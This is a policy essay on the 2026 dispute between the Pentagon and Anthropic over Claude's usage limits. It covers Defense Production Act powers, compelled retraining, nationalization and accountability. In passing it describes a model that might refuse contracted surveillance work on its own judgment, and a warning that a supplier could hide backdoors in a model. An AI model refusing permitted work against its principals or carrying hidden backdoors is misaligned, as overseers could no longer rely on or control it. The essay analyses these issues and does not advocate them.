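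Much of the recent argument about the Act is over Title III money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described funds going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". A company can turn down a subsidy, but Title I lets the government compel it to act.

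The government routinely uses the Defense Production Act by placing rated orders, which *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules defines as contracts, subcontracts or purchase orders in support of an approved program. Suppose a factory is building pumps for a brewery when a rated order arrives from the Navy. The factory has to accept the order, and if it cannot fill both on time, it has to deliver the Navy's pumps first. The Navy pays for its pumps, and the Act protects the factory if the brewery sues over the delay. Willfully refusing the order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

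The factory may still reject an order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Both exceptions come from a regulation, and the Commerce Department can override them.

Allocation goes further, letting the president decide how goods, services and facilities are shared out, and on what conditions, if he thinks national defense requires it. The government used this power during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, and has barely used it since. The official text of the statute on GovInfo bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds it scarce and critical. The Congressional Research Service describes that limit as covering all of Title I, but the text applies it to civilian distribution, so it might not protect a lab from an order that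 concerned only the Pentagon's copy of a model.

Congress has to keep renewing these powers. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals and a recent lapse in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Act was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended it. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law funds the government through December 11. The Act's extension probably ends then too.

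A House bill would renew the Act for five years and let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. The restriction might not limit the president much, since he can declare a national emergency himself and presidents have declared dozens.

### Essential, dangerous or both

Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Act at his February 24 meeting with Dario Amodei. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat that evening. According to Judge Lin, the threat was that the Department might designate Anthropic essential to national security and so compel it to drop its two restrictions.

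Hegseth is not known to have specified which part of the Act he meant. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, took him to mean Title I. Using Title I would have gone much further than President Biden's use of Title VII, which required AI companies to report on their training and safety tests. Republicans had already called that requirement overreach.

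Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply chain designation. But part of the idea remained in that day's posts. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump promised to use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply". Neither man named a law that requires a company to keep serving a customer that has just blacklisted it. The government never had to find such a law, because Anthropic had already offered to help with the move to another supplier.

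Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thought the threat to use the Act was hard to reconcile with the designation. Using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security "rather than a threat to it". She treated the threat as one of several signs that officials did not really fear sabotage. The Center for American Progress had also called the threats to use the Act and to designate Anthropic contradictory.

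But a supplier can be both essential and unreliable. If an island's only ferry company keeps threatening to cancel the winter sailings, the islanders have good reason to make it sail this year and to buy their own boat for next year. In April, the D.C. Circuit called the technology "vital" but still left the FASCSA designation in force. Lawfare doubted that the government's measures were legal but conceded that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

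This answers Lin only if the Department feared that Anthropic would withhold its model. Michael's memorandum also warned that a "hostile party" might hide biases or backdoors in it. Hegseth offered the two measures as alternatives, so he never had to defend both at once. But he was choosing between them on the same facts, and if Anthropic might sabotage its model, ordering it to supply Claude would have made the danger worse.

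### What an order could demand

The easiest order to defend would require Anthropic to supply Claude as it already sells it, but to put the Department ahead of other customers. If computing power ran short, Anthropic would run the Department's requests before a bank's. The Act plainly covers this. Rozenshtein calls the authority well established and notes that agencies already use it for software. Such an order would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because Claude as Anthropic sells it comes with a usage policy.

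He wanted the same model without the contract limits. The law is unclear here because the two sides would disagree about what the product is. Government lawyers could say that Claude's weights and abilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. They could add that Congress let the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he sees fit.

Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, which is good evidence that such a policy is one of its regular terms. But it gave the Department looser terms than the public gets and agreed to loosen them further, so their content was negotiable.

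Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. He may be right about the wording, but it fits this dispute poorly, because allocating something normally means dividing it among people who want it. The Department already had Claude and wanted to be freed from a promise about how to use it.

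Such an order would have changed little on the Department's own computers, where Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its policy. The Department would still have gained legal cover and perhaps a claim on later models.

If the Department got Claude without contract limits and then found that the model itself declined to help select targets, it might order Anthropic to train a version that complied. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, describe the February threat as this kind of demand, an attempt to make a company "redesign the safety architecture of its product". Forced retraining goes beyond the demand in Lin's account, which concerned the contract restrictions.

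The Act does not clearly cover orders to retrain a model. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that if Congress meant to make companies accept orders for products they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the opposite view. Past use of the Act does little to settle the question. In March 2020, President Trump invoked it to have General Motors build ventilators, which the company had never made, but General Motors was already preparing to build them with a partner and did not challenge the order in court.

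The government would have two decent arguments. First, the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which could describe training a model. Second, Anthropic already trains Claude Gov with different guardrails, partly so that it will handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse. It would therefore be hard for Anthropic to claim that it does not provide special training as a service. It could still say that it has never trained a model for the two uses it objects to.

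Rozenshtein expects the major questions doctrine to weigh against the government. The doctrine makes courts skeptical when officials claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes. He notes that the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine against the administration's emergency tariffs.

Even a lawful order would have to specify what the lab must deliver. The Navy can give a pump factory a drawing and check the pumps against it. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former lab engineer who writes as jhallard doubts that officials could write a specification for a retrained model, because researchers do not fully understand how a model's intelligence depends on the training that shapes its values. If the retrained model performed worse, the Department might struggle to tell whether the lab had done poor work or the task was impossible.

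A lab that received an order would probably comply under protest and ask a judge within days to block it, since refusing outright would risk prosecution. Often the government may not need to issue an order. Baker observes that merely having such a power available can be "sufficient leverage", though it was not sufficient with Anthropic.

### Steel mills, laundries and speech

If the Act does not authorize an order, the president might claim the power as commander in chief. President Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when a strike was about to close most of the country's steel mills. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills and run them.

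The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. At the time, the Defense Production Act did allow the government to requisition property, but the government had called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

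Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized his act, weakest when he defied Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress had not spoken. A priority order for an existing model has congressional authorization. Seizing a lab would be much harder to defend, because Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take over plants that refuse certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials", a phrase that fits an AI service poorly.

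If Congress authorized a seizure, the government would still have to pay the owner, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that such property can include trade secrets, and a model's weights would probably qualify. The government might also have to pay for more than the buildings and equipment. After the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner was also owed payment for the customers it lost.

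The compensation owed for nationalizing a lab could be enormous. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. That is more than twelve times the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for all its Defense Production Act work in fiscal 2027. A determined Congress could find the money, so the need to pay compensation does not rule out nationalization.

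Even if the government paid Anthropic for compelled retraining, the company could still object that the government may not force people to express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that deciding what Claude will help with is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's decision about what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same holds when a company leaves the judgment to an AI. Anthropic could answer her better than most companies could, because its staff wrote down the values they train Claude to hold.

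The argument is weaker for a model that only the government uses. An officer reading Claude's list of targets on a classified network would be unlikely to mistake it for Anthropic's opinion. The government could also argue that it was commissioning a tool whose answers are no more the company's speech than a radar's readings are its manufacturer's.

Courts came close to this issue in 2016, when Apple argued that an order to write software for unlocking an iPhone would compel it to speak. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case. In a separate iPhone case, a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request because the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion, but he considers the speech question unsettled.

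### Owning the lab

When a state nationalizes a company, it takes ownership and gains the right to decide whatever laws and contracts leave open. A government can get part of that control over a company without nationalizing it.

The state could buy shares in a lab. In 2025, the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, and the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in the rare-earth miner MP Materials. Shares do not always bring much control. The government agreed to be a passive owner of Intel, with no board seat. It got more control over U.S. Steel that year through a "golden share", which lets it veto specified decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in a lab could let the government veto model releases or changes to the usage policy.

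The state can also control a single product or the people who work on it. Claude Gov is a version of Claude only for government use, although Anthropic still trains it. Officials can use security clearances to decide who may work on a classified project, so if enough of a lab's work became classified, they would have a say over much of its staff.

Two proposals from 2026 would give the government its own models without requiring it to take over a lab. The Fox News op-ed proposed that the government own its core defense algorithms. Grogan argues that it should hold copies of open-weight models, because a government with the weights "commands the capability on its own terms". Holding copies requires no coercion and costs little. But Grogan's claim that open models have reached the frontier is too strong. The best ones trail the leading closed models by some months, and they come from Chinese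 developers. A government that wants the most capable model would still have to deal with a lab.

The best argument for the state owning a lab is that a private owner has an incentive to skimp on safety. The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that public ownership makes most sense when a private owner can save money by lowering quality in ways that no contract can fully specify. A lab racing its rivals can similarly shorten its safety testing, and an outsider may not know which of the missing tests mattered. A public owner with no investors to satisfy could take more time. The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons after 1946, when the government owned the plants and laboratories but hired companies and universities to run many of them.

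It is less clear that this government would wait. Hegseth's January memorandum ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", and the US would still be competing with China whoever owned the lab.

The same economists thought private ownership worked better where innovation mattered most, as it does in frontier AI. Jhallard makes the practical case with an imagined scenario in which the government first compels access to a model, which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. It then compels retraining, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors get scared, so the government has to guarantee the lab's debts, and it demands board seats and security clearances in return. The government ends up controlling a company that no longer builds the best models.

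The scenario is invented, and each step makes the next look more certain than it is, but its premise is sound. Much of a lab's knowledge is in the heads of people who can quit, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Jhallard points to Meta, which hired top researchers at enormous salaries but had still not caught up with the leading labs when he wrote. Researchers did work for the government on the atomic bomb, but their country was at war with one they feared might build it first.

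His argument also works best when the government takes over one lab and leaves the others alone. If it took over all of them, researchers would have fewer places to go, but officials would have no private American lab to compare with their own to see how far it had fallen behind.

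## The argument for giving the state the final say

Whether the state should have any of these powers depends on an argument that its supporters have mostly made in pieces, in social media posts, court briefs and podcast interviews. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Decisions about force and national security belong to institutions that the public can authorize and remove.
2. When a vendor limits how the military may use a critical tool, it is in effect making such a decision.
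3. Terms such as "autonomous weapon" and "mass surveillance" need interpretation, and whoever interprets them governs.
4. If every vendor set its own limits, one operation could fall under conflicting rules.
5. A supplier that can withdraw in a crisis has leverage that no private body should hold.

Conclusion: where the state and a lab disagree, the state decides.

The first two premises matter most. If both are true, a lab that limits a critical military tool is making a decision that belongs to someone else. The other three are practical reasons to dislike vendors' limits, and they closely follow three observations in Fried's Hudson Institute report. A person could accept all three and still regard the limits as ordinary contract terms.

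### Decisions about force

Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that public institutions should decide when and how the country fights. In an April post quoted by MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the commander in chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company". In the America First Policy Institute's response to Judge Lin's August ruling, Thayer likewise wrote that "those most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war, rather than "profit-seeking corporations". Amodei had already conceded the principle in a February statement, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

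The principle is attractive because mistakes in war harm people who had no part in the decision, and citizens need some way to punish whoever made it. Congress can question a secretary of war, the president can fire him, and voters can replace the president. A family that lost a son because of an AI company's bad decision could do little more than stop using its products.

Amodei's case for the company's limits depends on expertise. In Compact, Conor McGlynn quotes him as saying that Anthropic can be the "judge of what our models can do reliably", and that Congress, which ought to act, "doesn't move fast". This argument has some merit, because the lab that trained a model usually knows best where it fails, and an election can't make the model more accurate.

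But knowing a weapon's error rate is not enough to decide whether to use it. Suppose tests show that a model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher once in a thousand images. The lab's researchers are the right people to measure that rate. Whether it is tolerable depends on how often tired human analysts make the same mistake, what happens if nobody fires, and whether the target is in a desert or a city. Engineers have no special authority over those questions. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also depended less on reliability than on a view about what the law ought to forbid.

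Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), that the state used to guide innovation, but private, often transnational companies with more resources than many governments now drive it. Fried quotes his call to "disarm" AI by "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued at the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican that developers alone cannot set the ethical boundaries of their systems, because competition and money shape what they build.

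The encyclical supports the Department less than it might seem to. The pope denies that a lab may govern because it built the model, but he leaves open who may. His reasoning applies equally to an agency that thinks having a model on its own servers entitles it to decide how to use the model. Fried acknowledges that the encyclical does not decide the Anthropic case. Some Catholic moral theologians had already asked the D.C. Circuit in March to accept their brief supporting Anthropic.

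Congress and the courts are also "institutions the public can authorize and remove." The premise counts against a lab that wants to make military decisions, but it does not show that the secretary of war may make all of them. Whether the executive speaks for the public is a separate dispute.

### When a vendor's limit becomes a military decision

On March 5, a defense official accused Anthropic of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command" by limiting the military's lawful use of an important tool, Transport Topics reported. Amodei replied that Anthropic had sought only narrow exceptions, according to Fortune (2026). Former service secretaries and retired senior officers who had worked in that chain of command filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense.

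Emil Michael prefers to compare AI to aircraft. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), he recalls telling Anthropic, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to." When the military buys from Boeing or Lockheed, he said, it makes that decision itself. This is a good reply to a vendor that wants to approve missions. It is weaker against Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, which resembled a manufacturer's warning about what the plane can safely do. However, an air force can ignore such a warning in an emergency and accept the risk, while Anthropic's limit was a binding promise.

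The official's phrase is not literally true. A commander's order not to strike binds a pilot whatever aircraft she flies, but a usage policy covers only one product. The military is still free to do the same job with another product or with people. The policy amounts to a decision about force only when the military has no other practical way to do the job.

Lockheed Martin seems to have had alternatives to Anthropic's models. When the Department moved against Anthropic, Lockheed told reporters it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single vendor of language models "for any portion of our work" (The Republic carried the statement). A defense contractor has reasons to sound unworried, but if the statement is true, Anthropic's terms could affect little beyond which model Lockheed's engineers used, and the second premise is false in this case.

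It is much closer to the truth on classified networks. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, until shortly before the designation, Anthropic had the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Michael said in the interview that the Department was "single-threaded" on one vendor and that Hegseth needed time to bring in others. An analyst with a thousand secret intercepts to sort could not paste them into a public chatbot, so if Claude's terms ruled out the task, she had to do it by hand or leave it undone.

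Ukraine has had a similar experience with a much larger supplier, the United States. Until November 2024, Washington did not let it fire American long-range missiles at targets deep inside Russia. Ukraine had few other missiles that could reach them, so in practice the supplier's condition ruled out some targets and limited how Ukraine could fight the war.

The Department's case against Anthropic's limits conflicted with its threat to leave. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors, which made the threat credible. But if those vendors could already do the classified work, Anthropic's limits had little effect on what the Department could do.

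Anthropic soon stopped being the only vendor, but signing a contract with a rival does not immediately replace a tool. An official told Defense One (2026) that if a command had used one model with its combat data, that model would outperform a rival "just because you've trained on it for however long". A vendor's limit therefore matters most at first and less as users adapt to another model.

The military can come to depend on a model after buying it, so a vendor's restrictions can leave it worse off than if it had never bought the model. For example, an intelligence unit with forty translators might keep only five once it has a model that translates. If the vendor then forbids some kinds of translation, the unit has too few translators left to do that work itself. A defender of the labs could say that even a sole vendor takes nothing away from the military, which would have no model if the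 vendor had not sold it one, but that overlooks this dependence.

This is a good argument against new limits, but Anthropic's two limits had applied from the start, so no unit should have come to rely on Claude for either forbidden use. The government's lawyer made a stronger argument when she told the D.C. Circuit that more red lines might follow.

Without a test of dependence, the premise would cover every license term on every product the military buys. CCIA similarly objects that the D.C. Circuit's ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way of coercing ordinary vendors.

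### Who interprets the words

Fried first observes that the central terms in AI ethics are much less precise than they look. It is unclear what makes a use of AI offensive, what qualifies as a weapon, or when a human is meaningfully "in the loop". Fried considers these legal, political and strategic judgments, which democracies usually leave to legislatures, courts and military authorities. The idea that interpreting a rule amounts to making it is old. In a 1717 sermon, the English bishop Benjamin Hoadly told King George I that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver, rather than the person who wrote it.

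Michael gives two examples in his interview. In the first, a swarm of drones approaches a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and an AI system tells the real drones from the decoys and points a laser at them. By his account, Anthropic's people said they could probably "work on that". The second is the hypersonic missile case. In this telling, "a guy with a joystick" has two minutes to shoot the missile down, and Michael says Anthropic's people told him to call. He adds that Anthropic later denied giving that answer, and that 20 people were in the room.

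The laser sounds like an autonomous weapon because the machine picks the targets, although it fires at drones and would probably kill nobody. In the missile case, a person is at the controls, so it arguably falls outside a ban on fully autonomous weapons. If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic was more relaxed about the system that looks more autonomous. Its negotiators may have had good reasons, but an officer with only the contract could hardly have predicted their answers.

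Vague terms are common in contracts, however, and neither party normally gets to interpret them alone. Under standard federal contracts, a government contracting officer first decides what a disputed term means, and the contractor generally has to keep working while it appeals to a board or a court. Under a clause like that, the base would get its laser tonight, and a judge could decide next year whether the Department had broken its promise.

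A supporter of the doctrine could answer that next year is too late to matter and that the evidence would be classified. That is a fair objection, but it is also a reason to accept such a clause, which would let officials get their way when lives were at stake without removing the limit itself.

Anthropic's two restrictions also differ in how quickly questions about them need answers. Missile defense can require a decision within two minutes, but a program to profile Americans from their location records would take months to plan, which leaves plenty of time to ask what "mass surveillance" means. Without that restriction, the Department's lawyers would still have to interpret "lawful". The third premise shows that someone must interpret the rules, but only the first gives a reason why that person should be an official.

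### Conflicting limits

Fried also observes that an operation might comply with one provider's policy and violate another's, which would create uncertainty during a crisis. The blogger CDR Salamander dealt with a similar problem at NATO's headquarters in Kabul, where part of his job was to plan around "national caveats", the restrictions that each country put on its own troops. He says some countries did not let their troops leave base, and gives the example of a district where only 100 of 2,500 soldiers could go on combat missions.

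AI labs' differing rules could create an even more complicated version of this problem. Suppose the Marines have to evacuate an embassy. One lab's model analyzes the drone video, a second lab's model translates intercepted phone calls, and a third lab's model plans the convoy's route. The first lab forbids weapons targeting, the second forbids monitoring civilians, and the third forbids neither. The translated calls then reveal an ambush on the route. A staff officer would have to work out whether she may use the first model to find the gunmen on video and pass their position to a helicopter, and whether the second lab's rules allowed the calls to be translated at all.

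Conflicting rules are a reason to adopt common rules, but common rules can be strict. If the Department put Anthropic's two restrictions into every AI contract, its staff would face no more inconsistency than under "any lawful use". They would have less freedom, but that is a separate objection. OpenAI's published red lines already overlapped with Anthropic's on both subjects, so the companies' rules in early 2026 varied less than the argument suggests.

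The best reply is that only the state can make the rules uniform. If the labs agreed among themselves on what the military may do with their models, they would look like a cartel making foreign policy. If the rules should be uniform, then the state has a good claim to write them, whatever their content.

The governments that imposed those caveats in Afghanistan answered to their own voters, which a vendor does not. NATO, however, accepted their troops despite the caveats, evidently because it thought that soldiers with restrictions were better than no soldiers.

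### Leverage in a crisis

Fried's third observation is that, once AI becomes critical infrastructure, the ability to deny or suspend access gives a supplier leverage even if it never uses it. A general who thinks a vendor might cut him off may avoid operations the vendor would dislike. Dees (2026) writes in *A retired general’s warning* that a few "unaccountable private firms" have "effective veto power" over how the country can use the technology. O’Neill (2026), the America First Policy Institute's chief legal officer, argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure".

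A lab's leverage depends on what it can do after its model is deployed. Anthropic can do very little with Claude Gov. It cannot alter or shut down a deployed model, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the company cannot send out an update the way a phone maker can. It has to train a complete replacement, which the Department tests before anyone uses it. By August, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

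So Anthropic could not have switched Claude off mid-battle, and it had promised a smooth transition if the Department chose to stop using Claude. The Pentagon's top technology official responded by calling Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The insult did not address these points, but a buyer still has reason to want more than a chief executive's word, since the next chief executive may feel differently.

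Anthropic kept some slower kinds of leverage. It could refuse to supply the next model, which would leave the Department with an outdated copy within months. It could also sue over a breach of the usage policy. Both would take time, which the Department could use to switch suppliers.

The model's training is more troubling for the Department. The D.C. Circuit cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said the company trains Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and to respect values "such as individual privacy and political freedom". A model with that training might refuse a surveillance task that the contract allowed, without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

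That is a real risk, but it is hard to call it leverage, because Anthropic cannot turn the refusals on during a crisis to win a concession or turn them off as a reward. The refusals are more like a defect in a part, which the Department can look for in testing and cite as a reason to buy elsewhere.

The fifth premise applies much better to a model that the lab runs itself. OpenAI's agreement leaves the company in charge of its own filters on a cloud service, so it could presumably tighten them mid-operation. Even a lab that has signed an "any lawful use" clause keeps this leverage, because it could break its promise. An outage or bankruptcy could also cut off the service. If officials mainly fear being cut off, they should ask for a copy of the model that the lab cannot access, and worry less about the usage policy.

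### What the conclusion asks of a lab

"The state decides" could mean that the state decides what the military does, or that it decides what a lab must supply. The premises support the first claim much better than the second, which even the Department's allies hesitate over. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business", but he objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". On this view, a lab may refuse to sell, but if it does sell, it may not set limits on use.

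A military can do more with a restricted Claude than with no Claude, but the all-or-nothing rule makes sense if a partial supply creates dependence that the vendor can later exploit. The rule is therefore most convincing when there is only one vendor and its limits are vague or likely to grow. If a limit is clear and both sides have known about it from the start, planners can use something else for the restricted task.

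Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) offers a milder version of this argument. It rejects "private sovereignty" over national defense but would write scope limits, audits, incident reporting and enforceable remedies into government contracts. The state would still make the decision, within some limits it had agreed to in advance. A contract could easily include Anthropic's two restrictions as scope limits, so someone who believes the state should have the final say can still think the Department should have signed.

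Dees shares the Department's worries about dependence but wants a different remedy. He wants Washington to invest in open-source models that the government and its allies can "control, audit, and deploy without external constraint". That would remove vendors' leverage without the government having to override them. It would cost money, and the models might not be as good, but these are ordinary procurement problems.

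### Civilian releases and harm to third parties

Very little of this helps the Commerce Department's case for controlling Fable 5. In the military dispute, the state wanted fewer limits than the lab did, and in June it wanted more. Anthropic was selling the public a product that some officials thought too dangerous, not restricting a military tool or threatening to withdraw one, so the arguments about vetoes, conflicting vendor rules and sudden withdrawal do not apply. The principle that public institutions should decide national security matters still applies, and so does the point about interpretation, because someone has to decide what "too dangerous" means.

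The better argument for state control over releases is that a released model can hurt people who have no dealings with the lab. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to use power over someone against his will. Unlike the lab's customers, a hospital whose records an extortion gang encrypts with the model's help never agreed to the lab's terms. The lab earns money from each customer and bears little of the harm when one of them is a criminal. Suing afterward may not help, because the gang is probably abroad and the hospital may never learn which model the gang used. Dees, whose main interest is military, warns that without guardrails a model like Mythos would mean "open season for cybercriminals".

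This argument resembles the case for testing drugs and inspecting aircraft, and it does not depend on the president's powers as commander in chief. A person who sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon could accept all of it. To justify delaying a release on these grounds, the state has to show that the release would add to the danger, which is difficult if models already on the market can do the same thing, as Anthropic says its tests showed in June. The delay also has to do some good, for instance by giving hospitals time to fix their software, and it is justified only for as long as they need. Officials also have to count the harm that the delay does to defenders, who lose the model too.

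Fried describes nonproliferation as a second ground for controlling releases. On this view, Washington limits the spread of frontier models, as it does advanced chips, to stop rivals from copying or weaponizing them. That is a reason to keep a model from Chinese laboratories, but a weak one to keep it from a school in Denmark or, as happened in June, from Americans. According to an analysis Fried cites from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, at least seven Chinese developers have formidable systems that anyone can download. As those systems improve, the United States gains less by withholding its own, although a lead of a few months could still be worth having.

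Distinguishing the two kinds of control helps explain positions that otherwise look inconsistent. Amodei wanted contract limits on what the military could do with Claude, and also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. Both would make harmful uses of AI harder. Hegseth demanded fewer restrictions and Lutnick imposed more. Their actions are consistent if the principle is that the government decides, but they don't reflect a shared attitude to risk.

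Harm to outsiders is an awkward argument for an administration that holds that principle, because it also supports Anthropic's limits. Americans whose location records end up in a defense database are third parties to the Department's contract with a lab. An official could answer that the state should weigh the harm in both cases. But he would be protecting the public from a company's customers when he reviewed a release, whereas when he reviewed surveillance he would be judging a program that his own government wants to run.

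## The objection from democratic accountability

Critics object that when the state decides how AI is deployed, the decision is often made by a handful of executive officials, sometimes without a clear statute, usually in secret, and with the power to punish anyone who complains. Defenders of the sovereign AI doctrine treat the state as a body that citizens can authorize and remove, but in 2026 a few appointees made most of the decisions. Hegseth designated Anthropic based on a memorandum by the official who was negotiating against the company, and Lutnick signed the letter that led it to turn off two models worldwide.

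A person can make this objection without wanting the labs to have the final say over deployment. If a lack of accountability counts against officials, it has to count against companies too.

### Four tests

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) grades six ways of governing AI by standards from political theory. One comes from Mark Bovens, who holds that people with power are accountable if others can see what they do, make them justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences. Another comes from Philip Pettit, who objects to any uncontrolled power to interfere in other people's lives. For Pettit, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time and the slave could do nothing about it.

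These ideas suggest four tests. Authorization means the people bound by a decision gave someone the power to make it, usually through an election and a statute. Publicity means they can find out what was decided and why. Contestation means those affected can challenge the decision before someone independent. Correction means mistakes are discovered and remedied.

A county engineer who closes a bridge passes all four if state law lets her close unsafe bridges, she posts her inspection report, a trucking company can appeal the closure, and she reopens the bridge if what looked like a crack turns out to be a shadow.

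The military can't fully pass the publicity test, since nobody expects it to announce a target before a raid. But it can publish the rules it follows, brief members of Congress in private, and explain afterwards what went wrong.

### The party committee that gets the model first

The executive's case is strongest on authorization. Voters elected the president, the Senate confirmed Hegseth and Lutnick, and Congress passed the supply chain law that the D.C. Circuit applied in September. The complaint about missing statutes is fairer for the secondary boycott, for which the government's own lawyers could cite none, and for the June export controls, which stretched existing provisions. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, because officials need no statute to make a request and a court has little to review when a company agrees to one.

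Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress writes that, under the current system, the administration could decide that the Republican National Committee is a "trusted partner" entitled to the latest models before an election and that the Democratic National Committee is not, and could do so in secret. His example is hypothetical, and there is no sign that this has happened.

A party committee has a plausible claim to early access to a new model. Russian intelligence officers stole the Democratic National Committee's emails in 2016, and either party could reasonably ask to use the model to search its own network for weaknesses. An official could approve one party's request and never answer the other's.

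That decision would fail every test. No statute defines a trusted partner. Officials would not have to publish the list, so the Democrats might never learn that their rivals had the model, and they could hardly appeal a decision they didn't know about. If the story came out after the election, nobody could rerun the campaign. The main safeguard would be that someone at the lab, which would also know who its partners were, might tell a reporter.

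Conner has two other worries. The president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Officials could also secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users as a condition of release. Both would be harder to detect than the party committee, because officials could cite a classified test result that outsiders cannot check.

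A lab that received an improper demand could go to court, as Anthropic did. This works to some extent for a company that can afford two lawsuits at once. But the lab would also know that, according to Judge Lin's ruling, the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. A lab with several government contracts and a model waiting for release might make the demanded changes and say nothing.

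Conner objects that outsiders have no good way to tell a justified restriction from a corrupt one. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. This makes his objection more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on officials having been wrong about the danger.

### Minab and the test of correction

On February 28, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though some earlier Iranian counts were higher.

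Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the operation's first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not create targets itself.

By mid-March, reporters knew the likely cause. According to a preliminary finding, Central Command, which runs the war, had fired on coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade. In July, three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were in the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school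 strike, report reveals* (2026).

People still dispute how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who also blamed people. But Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unreleased report lists "an overreliance on AI" among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

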